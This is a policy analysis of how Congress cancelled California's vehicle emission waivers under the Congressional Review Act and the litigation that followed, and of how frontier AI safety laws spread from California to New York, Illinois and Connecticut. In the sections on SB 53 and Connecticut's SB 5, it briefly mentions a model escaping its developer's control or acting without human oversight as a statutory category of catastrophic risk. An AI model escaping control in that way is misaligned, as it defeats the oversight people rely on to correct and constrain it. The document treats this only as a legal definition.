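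California seems to have lost more Democratic support in the House over its plan to end sales of new gasoline cars than over any state's pause. Before the House voted, two adopting states, Maryland and Massachusetts, had paused the truck rule, while one had paused the car rule. If the pauses had moved Democrats, more of them should have voted for the truck resolutions than for the one on cars, but fewer did. Thirteen Democrats voted to cancel the waiver for Advanced Clean Trucks and ten voted for the resolution on truck engines, according to E&E News' *House votes to undo Biden EPA approval of California rules*.

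A narrower version of Segall's claim is plausible. Maryland was the first ACC II state to suspend the rule's penalties, and advocates had warned that a delay would hurt the whole coalition. Three days after the order, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Statement on Executive Order Delaying Maryland’s Gas Vehicle Ban* (2025) began "Hats off to Governor Moore" and called the 43% target unachievable. Lobbyists may well have mentioned Maryland to House Democrats in April, and could have mentioned Vermont and Oregon to senators before the Senate vote on May 22. But only one Senate Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, voted for the car resolution.

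The truck rules offer better evidence that pauses spread from state to state. After Oregon paused its rule, the Washington Trucking Association argued that Washington should too, because truckers on Interstate 5 would now find few chargers in Oregon. Washington paused its rule about three weeks later. Oregon's pause had made the rule harder to defend in Washington. Still, all five states faced the same tariffs, manufacturers and freeze on charger funding. Vermont's officials also said they had to act before carmakers began scheduling model year 2026 deliveries in July. Several states might have paused that spring even if Maryland had not.

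### Whether the targets were out of reach

Dealers and carmakers argued that the states paused the rule because it did not fit the market. The Vermont Vehicle and Automotive Distributors Association (2025) showed legislators that electric cars had risen from 7.1% of the state's sales in 2022 to 11.9% in 2024, and projected 14% for 2025. At that pace, sales would fall well below the quota after a year or two, even with the allowances.

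Subsidies were also disappearing. Vermont's vouchers, worth up to $10,000 for some buyers, had recently ended, and Maryland's tax credit had run out of money months before the end of the fiscal year. Peter Kitzmiller, president of the Maryland Automobile Dealers Association, considered the possible loss of the $7,500 federal tax credit a bigger problem than the loss of California's rules.

Kitzmiller also said that the industry had long preferred a uniform national standard, and that Maryland's delay did not change this. A pause was therefore unlikely to end the industry's campaign. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation praised Maryland's order in early April and, less than a month later, welcomed the House vote to cancel the waiver. In Vermont, State Senator Becca White warned that the governor was "giving our chips away" before any negotiation had begun.

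Environmental groups replied that the rule was working. Lindsey Mendelson of the Maryland Sierra Club cited 2023 data showing that electric cars had a larger share of sales in states with California's rules. That is true, but it is weak evidence that the rules caused the difference, because many of these states also have richer buyers, more generous subsidies and more voters who care about climate change. The difference could also be small, as in Vermont, where electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up about 12% of new registrations in 2024, compared with about 10% nationally.

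Comparing manufacturers within one state avoids that problem. Reichmuth reported that in California in 2024, about 30% of the cars Hyundai sold were electric or plug-in hybrid, compared with 5% for Honda. Hyundai offered six such models, while Honda's only fully electric one was built by General Motors. Because both companies' buyers had the same chargers and subsidies, the gap suggests that supply was holding back sales at some companies, which a quota on manufacturers can fix. It doesn't show that every company could have reached Hyundai's share in Vermont or Maryland, where fewer people were buying electric cars.

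## How Congress revoked California's waivers and what the courts have done since

On June 12, 2025, President Trump signed three resolutions cancelling California's waivers for ACC II, Advanced Clean Trucks and the Heavy-Duty Omnibus rule. States that had paused their electric-car quotas that spring, and could have resumed them at any time, lost that option. EPA had refused or withdrawn California waivers before, but a later EPA granted or restored them each time. This time Congress acted under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), which bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in much the same form. Two lawsuits now depend largely on whether the CRA covers waivers.

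### The reversals of 2008 and 2019

EPA has denied California a waiver in full only once, as Judge Beryl Howell noted in her *Memorandum Opinion* of September 2026. In 2008, under President George W. Bush, the agency denied a waiver for the state's first greenhouse-gas limits. It granted the same waiver on July 8, 2009, under President Obama.

The second reversal took away a waiver that was already in use. EPA had approved ACC I on January 9, 2013. In August 2018 it proposed to withdraw the parts of that waiver that covered greenhouse gases and the ZEV mandate, and it did so on September 27, 2019, leaving the LEV standards in place. Section 209(b) sets out how EPA grants a waiver but has no provision for withdrawing one, so the agency's power to do this was open to dispute. On March 14, 2022, under President Biden, EPA restored the waiver, having questioned whether a withdrawal so long after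 the original decision was valid.

In the meantime, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen signed separate agreements with California to keep cutting emissions, partly because they had already paid for cleaner fleets. Other states could make little use of these agreements as a legal model, because the First Circuit had ruled in 2000 that section 177 does not let a state copy a contract.

Both reversals lasted only until the other party won the presidency. In 2019 EPA had to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons a court could review. It avoided most of that work in 2025 by sending the waivers to Congress.

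### How the Congressional Review Act cancels a rule

Congress passed the Congressional Review Act (CRA) in 1996 to give itself a quick way to reject federal regulations. Before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both chambers and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit and legal research agency. Congress then generally has sixty days to act on it.

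The law matters most in the Senate. If a committee holds a resolution of disapproval for twenty days, thirty senators can force it onto the calendar. Debate lasts at most ten hours, and no one may amend or postpone the resolution. Senators therefore can't filibuster it, and it needs only a simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 votes.

Once the president signs the resolution, the rule no longer has effect. The agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form", or issue a new rule that is substantially the same, unless Congress later passes a law that specifically allows it. A future president therefore could not restore a cancelled rule without Congress, the way Obama and Biden restored the waivers. It is unclear how different a replacement must be. Howell expected that opponents would challenge any later California regulation that even slightly resembled a cancelled one,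 and that the state could spend years defending it.

Another clause, section 805, bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the CRA. Courts will therefore usually not review a claim that an agency or a chamber of Congress broke the CRA's procedures.

But the CRA applies only to rules. It uses the definition in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on federal agency decisions, which distinguishes rules from orders. A rule sets policy for the future, while an order settles a particular case, such as an application for a license. The CRA also excludes any "rule of particular applicability", one addressed to a specific party. If a waiver is an order, or a rule that concerns only California, Congress cannot use the CRA's fast procedure to revoke it.

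### How EPA and Congress used it in 2025

For decades EPA had treated its waivers as orders. In its 2009 decision, it explained that it was applying an existing law to California's request and deciding only that state's rights. It acknowledged that other states could then copy the standards, but attributed this to other laws.

On February 14, 2025, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin announced in the Oval Office that the agency would send Congress "rules" granting three California waivers. EPA had approved one of them in 2023 and the other two at the end of 2024, and had stated in the notices that the Congressional Review Act (CRA) did not apply. Project 2025, the conservative Heritage Foundation's 2023 plan for the next Republican administration, had already recommended that Congress use the CRA against EPA's regulations and "quasi-regulatory actions".

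GAO had already concluded in November 2023 that EPA's 2022 decision on ACC I was an order rather than a rule, because EPA had considered the facts of one program and given one state a form of permission with immediate effect. On March 6, 2025, GAO applied the same reasoning to the new submissions. It added that even if such a decision counted as a rule, it would be a rule of particular applicability. GAO had asked EPA why it was submitting documents in which it had stated that the CRA did not apply to them, but EPA never explained.

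The Senate parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who advises on procedure, heard arguments from both sides and agreed with GAO. The House voted for the resolutions anyway, on April 30 and May 1.

Several senators did not want to override the parliamentarian openly, so on May 21 Majority Leader John Thune offered an alternative, a point of order that the Senate adopted. Under it, a resolution gets the fast procedure if it meets the requirements of section 802, the part of the CRA that governs these resolutions, or if GAO has found the agency's action to be a rule. GAO had found that the waivers were not rules, so the waiver resolutions could qualify only under the first condition, and the Senate in effect decided for itself that they met it.

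The Senate then voted 51 to 44 to cancel the waiver for ACC II, nine votes short of what would have been needed to overcome a filibuster. It also passed the two truck resolutions. When Trump signed the car resolution, he wrote that the Constitution "does not allow one State special status" to set standards for the whole country, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*.

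### What the adopting states lost and kept

The resolutions named only EPA's decisions about California, but eleven other states and the District of Columbia lost the power to enforce ACC II on the same day. States that had copied either truck rule also lost the power to enforce it. None of these jurisdictions had its own waiver to defend or the right to ask EPA for one.

The states did not have to repeal their regulations, which could become enforceable again if a court restored the waivers. Congress also left sections 177 and 209(b) unchanged, so California could still ask for new waivers.

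California's older waivers, including those for ACC I and the original greenhouse-gas limits, also remained in effect, so a state could still require cleaner gasoline cars than the federal rules did. But ACC I's electric-car quota ended after model year 2025, so the adopting states lost the part of the program that had caused most of the political trouble.

Losing a waiver also makes it harder for California to meet federal air limits. The state counts on its vehicle rules in the plans it must submit under the Clean Air Act. If those plans fall short without the rules, it has to find the missing reductions elsewhere, and EPA can impose sanctions, including a loss of highway funds. A state such as Connecticut, which has written California's standards into its federally approved plan, faces the same risk if it loses standards that the plan relies on. Such a state would have a harder time finding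 substitutes because it can't write its own limits for new cars.

### California's replacement rules

After Congress revoked the ACC II waiver, carmakers were unsure which California standards their new cars had to meet, and the state risked having none it could enforce. CARB therefore first responded with emergency rules that readopted the ACC I standards as an alternative to ACC II. The older standards already had a waiver, so California could fall back on them and adopting states could lawfully copy them.

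On June 12, 2025, the day Trump signed the resolutions, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered CARB to start work on a successor to ACC II. CARB has since been developing new car standards under the name Drive Forward. California would need a waiver for them from the EPA, which is trying to eliminate the state's existing waivers. Even an EPA willing to grant one would have to show that doing so did not amount to reissuing the cancelled waiver.

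A future EPA might get around the second obstacle, the CRA's ban on issuing a new rule that is substantially the same as a cancelled one. It could return to the view that waivers are orders rather than rules, and argue that the ban does not apply to them. Opponents would sue, and no court has yet decided the question.

For trucks, California tried to rely on a contract, the Clean Truck Partnership of July 2023. The main truck manufacturers had promised CARB that they would follow its rules whatever happened to the state's legal authority. In return, CARB had agreed to align its nitrogen-oxide limits with EPA's from 2027 and give companies more notice of new requirements. After Congress cancelled the truck waivers, CARB still expected the companies to comply.

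Truck makers Daimler, International, Paccar and Volvo sued CARB in August 2025, arguing that it could not use its agreement with them to enforce standards that federal law now preempted. The Justice Department joined the case on their side. A federal judge temporarily blocked CARB from enforcing the agreement that October, and CARB sued the manufacturers in state court for breach of contract. A contract is a poor substitute for a waiver once the other party wants to leave and has the federal government's support. The carmakers' 2019 agreements had worked better because those companies wanted to keep them.

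### The eleven-state lawsuit

On the day Trump signed the resolutions, California sued in the federal court for Northern California, joined by ten other states that had adopted at least one of the three cancelled programs. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, the states argued that EPA had no legal power to relabel the waivers and did so as a pretext, and that Congress had previously used the CRA only on federal rules of general applicability. They also claimed that the resolutions violated the separation of powers and the constitutional protections of state authority, including the Tenth Amendment.

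In September 2025, the government asked the court to dismiss the case. "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law," EPA wrote in its motion, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025).

The states have much the better case on what a waiver is. GAO, the parliamentarian and EPA's own notices all support them. But the government may not need to win that argument, because Congress could have revoked the waivers through an ordinary law, and a joint resolution that both chambers pass and the president signs is a law. The filibuster is only a Senate rule, and the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. The CRA describes its fast procedure as an exercise of that power, and either chamber may change the procedure at any time.

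Precedent in the states' chosen court also makes their CRA claims difficult. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the trial court, held that enacting a disapproval resolution is an action under the CRA. Section 805 therefore prevented the Ninth Circuit from considering whether the Interior Department had submitted a regulation too late. The states can reply that everyone in that case agreed the regulation was a rule. Howell drew the same distinction in her case, but it may not apply to resolutions that are already law.

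The states are therefore more likely to convince a judge that EPA mislabelled the waivers than to get the waivers back. To restore them, the court would have to hold that the mislabelling, or the way Congress singled out California, makes the signed resolutions invalid.

The case has moved slowly. The states filed an amended complaint in October 2025. In December the court refused to let Texas and several trade groups join the government's side because the federal defendants already represented their interests. It also refused to let an electric-vehicle trade group join the states. A trucking association and a construction industry group appealed the refusal to the Ninth Circuit.

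The trial judge heard argument in February 2026. Shepardson (2026) reported in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that the case was still pending on November 4. Nearly a year and a half after the resolutions, the adopting states did not know whether they had permanently lost ACC II.

### Six more waivers in 2026

On June 12, 2026, exactly a year after Trump signed the first resolutions, EPA used the same method again and sent Congress four more waivers. It sent another two on July 22, bringing the total to nine with the three from 2025.

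| What the waiver covers | Granted | Sent to Congress | Result by December 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Clean Trucks | 2023 | 2025 | Cancelled June 12, 2025 |
| ACC II | December 2024 | 2025 | Cancelled June 12, 2025 |
| Heavy-Duty Omnibus | December 2024 | 2025 | Cancelled June 12, 2025 |
| First greenhouse-gas limits for cars | July 8, 2009 | June 12, 2026 | No Senate vote |
| ACC I | January 9, 2013 | June 12, 2026 | No Senate vote |
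| ACC I, reinstatement | March 14, 2022 | June 12, 2026 | No Senate vote |
| Small engines, such as those in lawn mowers | End of 2024 | June 12, 2026 | No Senate vote |
| Ships at berth | 2023 | July 22, 2026 | Both chambers voted to cancel |
| Harbor craft | 2025 | July 22, 2026 | Both chambers voted to cancel |

The June submission threatened adopting states more than the table suggests. Those states had fallen back on ACC I after losing ACC II, and three of the four waivers concerned ACC I or the greenhouse-gas limits that came before it. Guillén (2026) writes in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* that if Congress cancelled the waivers, carmakers would face no federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from tailpipes.

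EPA could reach so far back because the CRA's review period starts when an agency submits a rule, although Congress designed the law for rules that have not yet taken effect. EPA had never submitted the waivers, so it now claimed that earlier administrations had denied Congress its chance to review them. On the form for each waiver, it listed the proposed effective date as "N/A". By the same reasoning, EPA could send Congress any of the dozens of other California waivers it has granted since the CRA became law.

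In its press release, EPA also argued that the waivers were rules because they had "prospective, national effects," giving force to standards in California and in the states that had copied them under section 177. On this view, each new adoption makes a waiver look more like a national rule, which Congress can cancel by simple majority. The adoptions that strengthened California's position in 1997 and 2009 would therefore make its waivers easier to revoke.

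Holt Edwards of the law firm Bracewell (2026) told S&P Global that going through Congress probably put EPA on firmer legal ground than withdrawing the waivers itself. This route also let EPA avoid defending a position in court. Fuel producers had been challenging the 2022 reinstatement of the ACC I waiver, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case in 2024, reasoning that carmakers plan years ahead and might not build different cars if the waiver disappeared. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025, finding that the producers would probably recover at least some sales. EPA then had the case put on hold repeatedly, telling the D.C. Circuit in March 2026 that it might take action that would make a ruling unnecessary.

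### Judge Howell's ruling

This time, California sued EPA before Congress voted, filing in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., on June 22, 2026. In its complaint, the state argued that the Administrative Procedure Act classifies grants of "statutory exemptions" as orders, not rules (California Attorney General, 2026).

The case went to Judge Howell, who expressed doubts about both sides' arguments at the August 19 hearing. *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump's air waiver rollback* (Guillén, 2026) reported that she worried agencies could "willy-nilly decide" what was a rule and what was an order, but also questioned whether she had the power to hear the case.

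On September 2 she granted California a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. She addressed section 805 by treating EPA's reclassification of the waivers as rules and its later report to Congress as separate actions. She held that section 805 protects the report from review because the CRA requires it. But the CRA takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, so, she reasoned, deciding whether something is a rule is an ordinary agency decision that courts may review. Otherwise, an agency could shield any decision from judicial review by calling it a rule and reporting it to Congress.

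EPA argued that there was only one action. Its lawyer said the determination that the waivers were rules was "embodied in the report sent to Congress". The agency relied on *Mullin v. Doe*, a 2026 case about immigrants' temporary protection from deportation, in which the Supreme Court read a ban on reviewing any "determination" to cover the decisions leading up to it. Howell replied that the immigration statute covered determinations "with respect to" a subject, a broader phrase than the CRA's "under this chapter". That statute also dealt with border policy, where presidents have unusually wide discretion.

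California also had to show an injury that a court could remedy. Howell thought there was a real danger that Congress would cancel the waivers, but held that it did not count because courts may not stop Congress from legislating. She accepted two narrower injuries. If the waivers were orders, and therefore licenses, reclassifying them took away California's right to a warning and a chance to correct any fault before EPA began to withdraw them. The state also had to start spending immediately on substitute air-quality measures, which take years to prepare.

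On the merits, EPA denied having reclassified anything, so it gave no reasons for doing so and cited no statute that allowed it. Howell found that each waiver resulted from a decision about specific facts and applied by its terms only to California. Section 177 did not change this, because an order can affect many people without becoming a rule. She added that only a minority of states followed California, so the waivers did not have national effects even by EPA's own test.

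That last point is weaker than the rest, since those states account for about 40% of new car registrations and carmakers plan for them as a bloc, but the ruling doesn't depend on it. The harder question is whether reclassifying the waivers can be separated from reporting them to Congress. EPA had little reason to relabel them except to send them to Congress, so an appeals court might well treat the two steps as one decision, which section 805 would then protect from judicial review. If Howell's distinction is upheld, courts can stop an agency from misusing the label, but only before Congress acts.

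The injunction applies only to EPA. In her *Order* (Howell, 2026), the judge told the agency to restore the position before June 12, correct its public statements, and not give effect to these "and other such reclassifications". She did not order Congress to return the reports. California had not asked for that, and both sides agreed she had no power to do it.

### The appeal and the votes that followed

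Howell extended her findings to the two vessel waivers on September 11, declaring that EPA had improperly sent them to Congress. The administration appealed her first ruling four days later (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*).

Despite the ruling on vessels, the House passed two resolutions against California waivers that same week (World Resources Institute, *Statement*, 2026). One would cancel the waiver for harbor craft, which include tugs and ferries (Murray, *House Votes To End California Harbor Craft Waiver*, 2026).

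The Senate was expected to vote in September on some of the four waivers from June but did not, and by November officials had told Shepardson that it had effectively run out of time under its rules. Howell's injunction may have made some senators hesitate, though no public account establishes that. ACC I survived 2026, so the adopting states could keep requiring California-certified cars.

On November 4, Thune and other senior Republicans, including John Barrasso, Tom Cotton and Shelley Moore Capito, asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. They accused Howell of taking over Congress's authority to run its own procedures despite an express limit on judicial review. Their accusation overstates what she did, since both chambers could still vote on everything they had received.

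Within a month, the Senate used that freedom to revoke the waiver for ships at berth, as Stone (2026) reported on December 3 in *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships*. By December 7, both chambers had voted to overturn both vessel waivers, according to gCaptain's *Congress Votes to Roll Back California's Controversial Ship and Harbor Craft Emissions Rules* (2026). EPA had submitted these two waivers almost six weeks after the other four, which may be why the Senate still had time to act. California had a court ruling that the submission was improper, but Congress voted anyway. Once the president signs the resolutions, California will have to challenge an act of Congress, as the eleven states are already doing over ACC II.

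## How frontier AI laws spread between states without an opt-in system

New York and Illinois each enacted a close copy of California's frontier AI law within ten months of its signing, and Connecticut enacted one part of it. None of them needed federal permission, so there is no waiver for Congress to cancel. But a copy adds less for AI than for cars, because a car standard covers only cars sold in states that adopt it, while a safety plan published under California's AI law already covers the model everywhere. States that follow California on AI mainly add enforcers, penalties, new duties and a backup in case California repeals its law.

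### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) explains that SB 1047 would have made developers liable for severe harms, required them to be able to shut their models down completely, and made cloud companies monitor their customers. SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

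California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires them to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

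Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

Under SB 53, each company chooses its own tests and risk thresholds and must then follow them. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already voluntarily publishing frameworks that set these out. The law therefore mostly turned existing industry practice into a legal duty.

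### New York replaces its own bill with California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The original bill was much stricter. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

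Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Phillips-Robins and Singer suspect that she also saw California's approach as less likely to provoke the industry (*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, 2026).

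The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text with a version of California's. They removed the release ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk now match California's.

New York kept some features of its own. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements without a new vote in the legislature. Large developers must fund this office through fees and tell it who owns them. The act has no whistleblower section, probably because New York's general whistleblower law may already apply.

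### Illinois adds audits and Connecticut takes one part

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It uses the same definitions and thresholds as the other two laws, but it is the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers. Two earlier attempts to require audits had failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that New York removed an outside-evaluation requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it.

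The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

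The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met the law's disclosure rules. It does not have to test whether the model is dangerous, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. But without an audit, officials and the public must rely largely on the company's account and on whistleblowers.

Connecticut copied only the whistleblower protections. They are one section of SB 5, a 74-page online safety law that Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27, 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). Lamont had threatened to veto a broader AI bill, and the legislature replaced it with a set of narrower rules (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 5 in Five*). SB 5 also narrows the definition of catastrophic risk, leaving out a model that escapes its developer's control (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026).

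| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut SB 5, section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 | May 27, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | October 1, 2026 |
| Geographic limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | None stated for most duties | Developers doing business in the state |
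| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No reports required |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership disclosure | No | Every two years | Every year | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1,000 per violation |
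| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; new office for disclosure filings | Attorney general; emergency management agency for disclosure filings | Attorney general |

The table lists the main penalties. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership disclosure. In early December 2026, California's was the only one of the three disclosure laws in effect, so there was no record yet of how several states would enforce such laws at once.

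### Bills that have not passed

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* counts only a handful of frontier AI bills in each session, among the thousands of AI bills the firm tracks.

Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan, introduced one of the most demanding frontier AI bills, H.B. 4668, in June 2025, a year before Illinois enacted its own audit rule. The bill would require published safety plans, whistleblower protections and annual outside audits, but not incident reports. Its threshold is based on spending instead of computing power, and it would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in total and at least $5 million on a single model. CSIS reported in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to final approval.

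Massachusetts was also considering a bill, S. 2630. Like California's law, it would only require developers to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators. A legislator in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, introduced a transparency bill that overlapped with SB 53, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer's article on New York. The Utah bill had not become law by July 2026, when Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind. No state with a Republican governor had enacted one by then.

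CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed, while bills close to what companies already did became law. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act fit that pattern. Illinois's audit requirement is a partial exception, since neither California nor New York had been able to pass one.

### Why Illinois could go further than California

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the federal ban on state car standards. Unless Congress or the Constitution prevents it, a state can regulate developers under its ordinary lawmaking power without waiting for California to act.

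States also don't have to copy California's frontier AI law exactly. Under section 177, a state that wanted California's car rules plus an extra inspection of manufacturers could have run into the identicality requirement or the ban on a third vehicle. Illinois wrote audits into its AI law without facing those limits. New York could likewise set a shorter reporting deadline, and Connecticut could adopt a single part of California's law and cut the maximum fine to $1,000.

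This freedom also allows laws that match today to diverge later. SB 53 directs a California agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. If California's legislature changed the 10^26 threshold, the New York and Illinois thresholds would not change with it. A developer could then be covered in one state and not in another, a mismatch that the identicality requirement largely prevents for cars.

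States still face legal limits. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Courts have also read the Constitution to limit how far a state may burden commerce beyond its borders, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's law may be more likely than California's to survive a challenge under this doctrine, because it covers only models with some connection to New York.

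### OpenAI's case for "reverse federalism"

OpenAI wants states to limit how much their frontier AI laws differ. In a May 2026 Politico interview, reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described a plan to have large states "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He calls this reverse federalism because the states would settle on a rule before Congress does.

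Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that state laws should share three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warned that other additions could lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork that regulators would struggle to enforce and would divert money from safety. Lehane's company also wants federal experts, who have access to classified information, to handle technical testing and national security risks.

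The case for matching laws is fairly strong, because a developer can write one framework and publish it once for all three states. If each state defined catastrophic risk differently, the company might have to run and document several assessments of the same model without making it any safer. Lehane's concern for start-ups is less convincing, because these laws apply only to companies that train a model above the computing threshold, and most of the duties begin only at $500 million in revenue.

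Lawyers disagree about whether the states have achieved this uniformity. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as adding to a patchwork. The text of the laws mostly supports the first view, since all three share core definitions and a company can meet the strictest version of each duty everywhere. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline.

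Critics worry about who would choose the standard. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* portrays the plan as an effort to make state rules as favorable to the company as possible. New York's retreat from its stricter bill is consistent with that concern. Illinois's SB 315 is harder to explain this way, because it imposed an audit requirement that no state had imposed on OpenAI or Anthropic before, and both companies supported it, according to Duball and White's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. Still, a company may accept an audit because it prefers one to a release ban or liability for harm.

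Copying also makes it harder to discover better rules. Lehane lists audits among the shared elements, but no state's law would include them if Illinois had copied California and New York exactly. The next useful addition might look like policy creep until some state passes it. Lehane offers no test for distinguishing useful additions from policy creep, so in practice an addition may count as legitimate once the large developers accept it.

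Another objection is that the states would eventually lose their laws under the plan. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 would write the state rules into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warns that preemption could take effect long before the federal government had the tests and auditors needed to replace the state laws, which would leave a period with no working rules at all.

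### What another state adds

A carmaker can sell a dirtier version of a car in states without California's standards, but a frontier developer has much less reason to write a separate safety framework for other states. Once it publishes its framework for California, people in Texas can read it too, and the precautions it describes usually apply to the AI model as a whole. A state that copies SB 53 therefore gives its residents little new information, though the texts of the laws show what else it can give them.

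Similar laws in other states add enforcers. Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53, so no one else could bring a case if that office lacked the staff or the will. From January 2027, the attorneys general of New York and Illinois can act under their own laws. The additional enforcers are more valuable because incident reports are confidential in all three states, so the public can't check whether officials are following up on them.

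But sending the companies' reports to more recipients does not guarantee more scrutiny. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California nor New York has set out how officials should analyze the reports. New York's new office may help more than an additional recipient would, because it has its own funding and can write rules. California gave the work to existing agencies.

A developer can face larger total penalties when several states have frontier AI laws. Suppose a large developer fails to publish a required report in 2028, and each state treats this as one violation. It would face at most $1 million in each of the three states, or $3 million in total. If it failed to do so again, the maximum would be $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two, or $7 million in total. Under all three laws, the duties are in addition to those under other laws, so complying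 in one state would not excuse a violation in another.

Even $7 million is 1.4% of revenue for a developer that just reaches the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for a larger one. Car penalties grow with the number of missing vehicles, up to $46 million for the manufacturer in the Vermont example. New York's original fine of up to $10 million for a first violation would have added more than the fines in all three current laws combined, so aligning with California greatly reduced New York's contribution.

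A follower state can change the most by adding new duties, because a new duty in one state may in effect apply to the whole country. Illinois's audit covers how a developer applies its framework to its frontier models wherever people use them, and anyone can read the published report. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents means that some government will hear about an incident up to 12 days before California's deadline. Illinois also requires machine-readable risk summaries, which would make it easier for researchers anywhere to compare companies.

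A fourth state that enacted SB 53 word for word would add only one more enforcer and up to $1 million in possible penalties per violation. Its legislators might reasonably ask whether such a law was worth passing, and they would have more to show for one that added to SB 53. This works against OpenAI's plan, because the less an identical law achieves, the more reason each new state has to depart from SB 53.

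New York and Illinois wrote out the definitions and duties in full in their frontier AI laws, so both laws would continue if California repealed SB 53 or a court struck it down. By contrast, New York lost its electric-car quota in 1998 because California had dropped the same rule.

The protection is incomplete, though. If California had repealed SB 53 in 2026, no other state's disclosure law would have been in effect, and Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. New York's law does not cover models that a company trains and uses only in other states, so it could miss some of the internal-use risks that SB 53 covers. Congress could also preempt all three laws at once.

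Whistleblower rules are the part of frontier AI laws most like a car standard, because employment law usually protects only people who work in the state that passed it. California's rules may not help an engineer in Connecticut. SB 53 doesn't specify where a protected employee must work, so a court might have to decide. Connecticut's whistleblower section is therefore less redundant than its small fine makes it seem, although its value depends on how many frontier safety staff work there.

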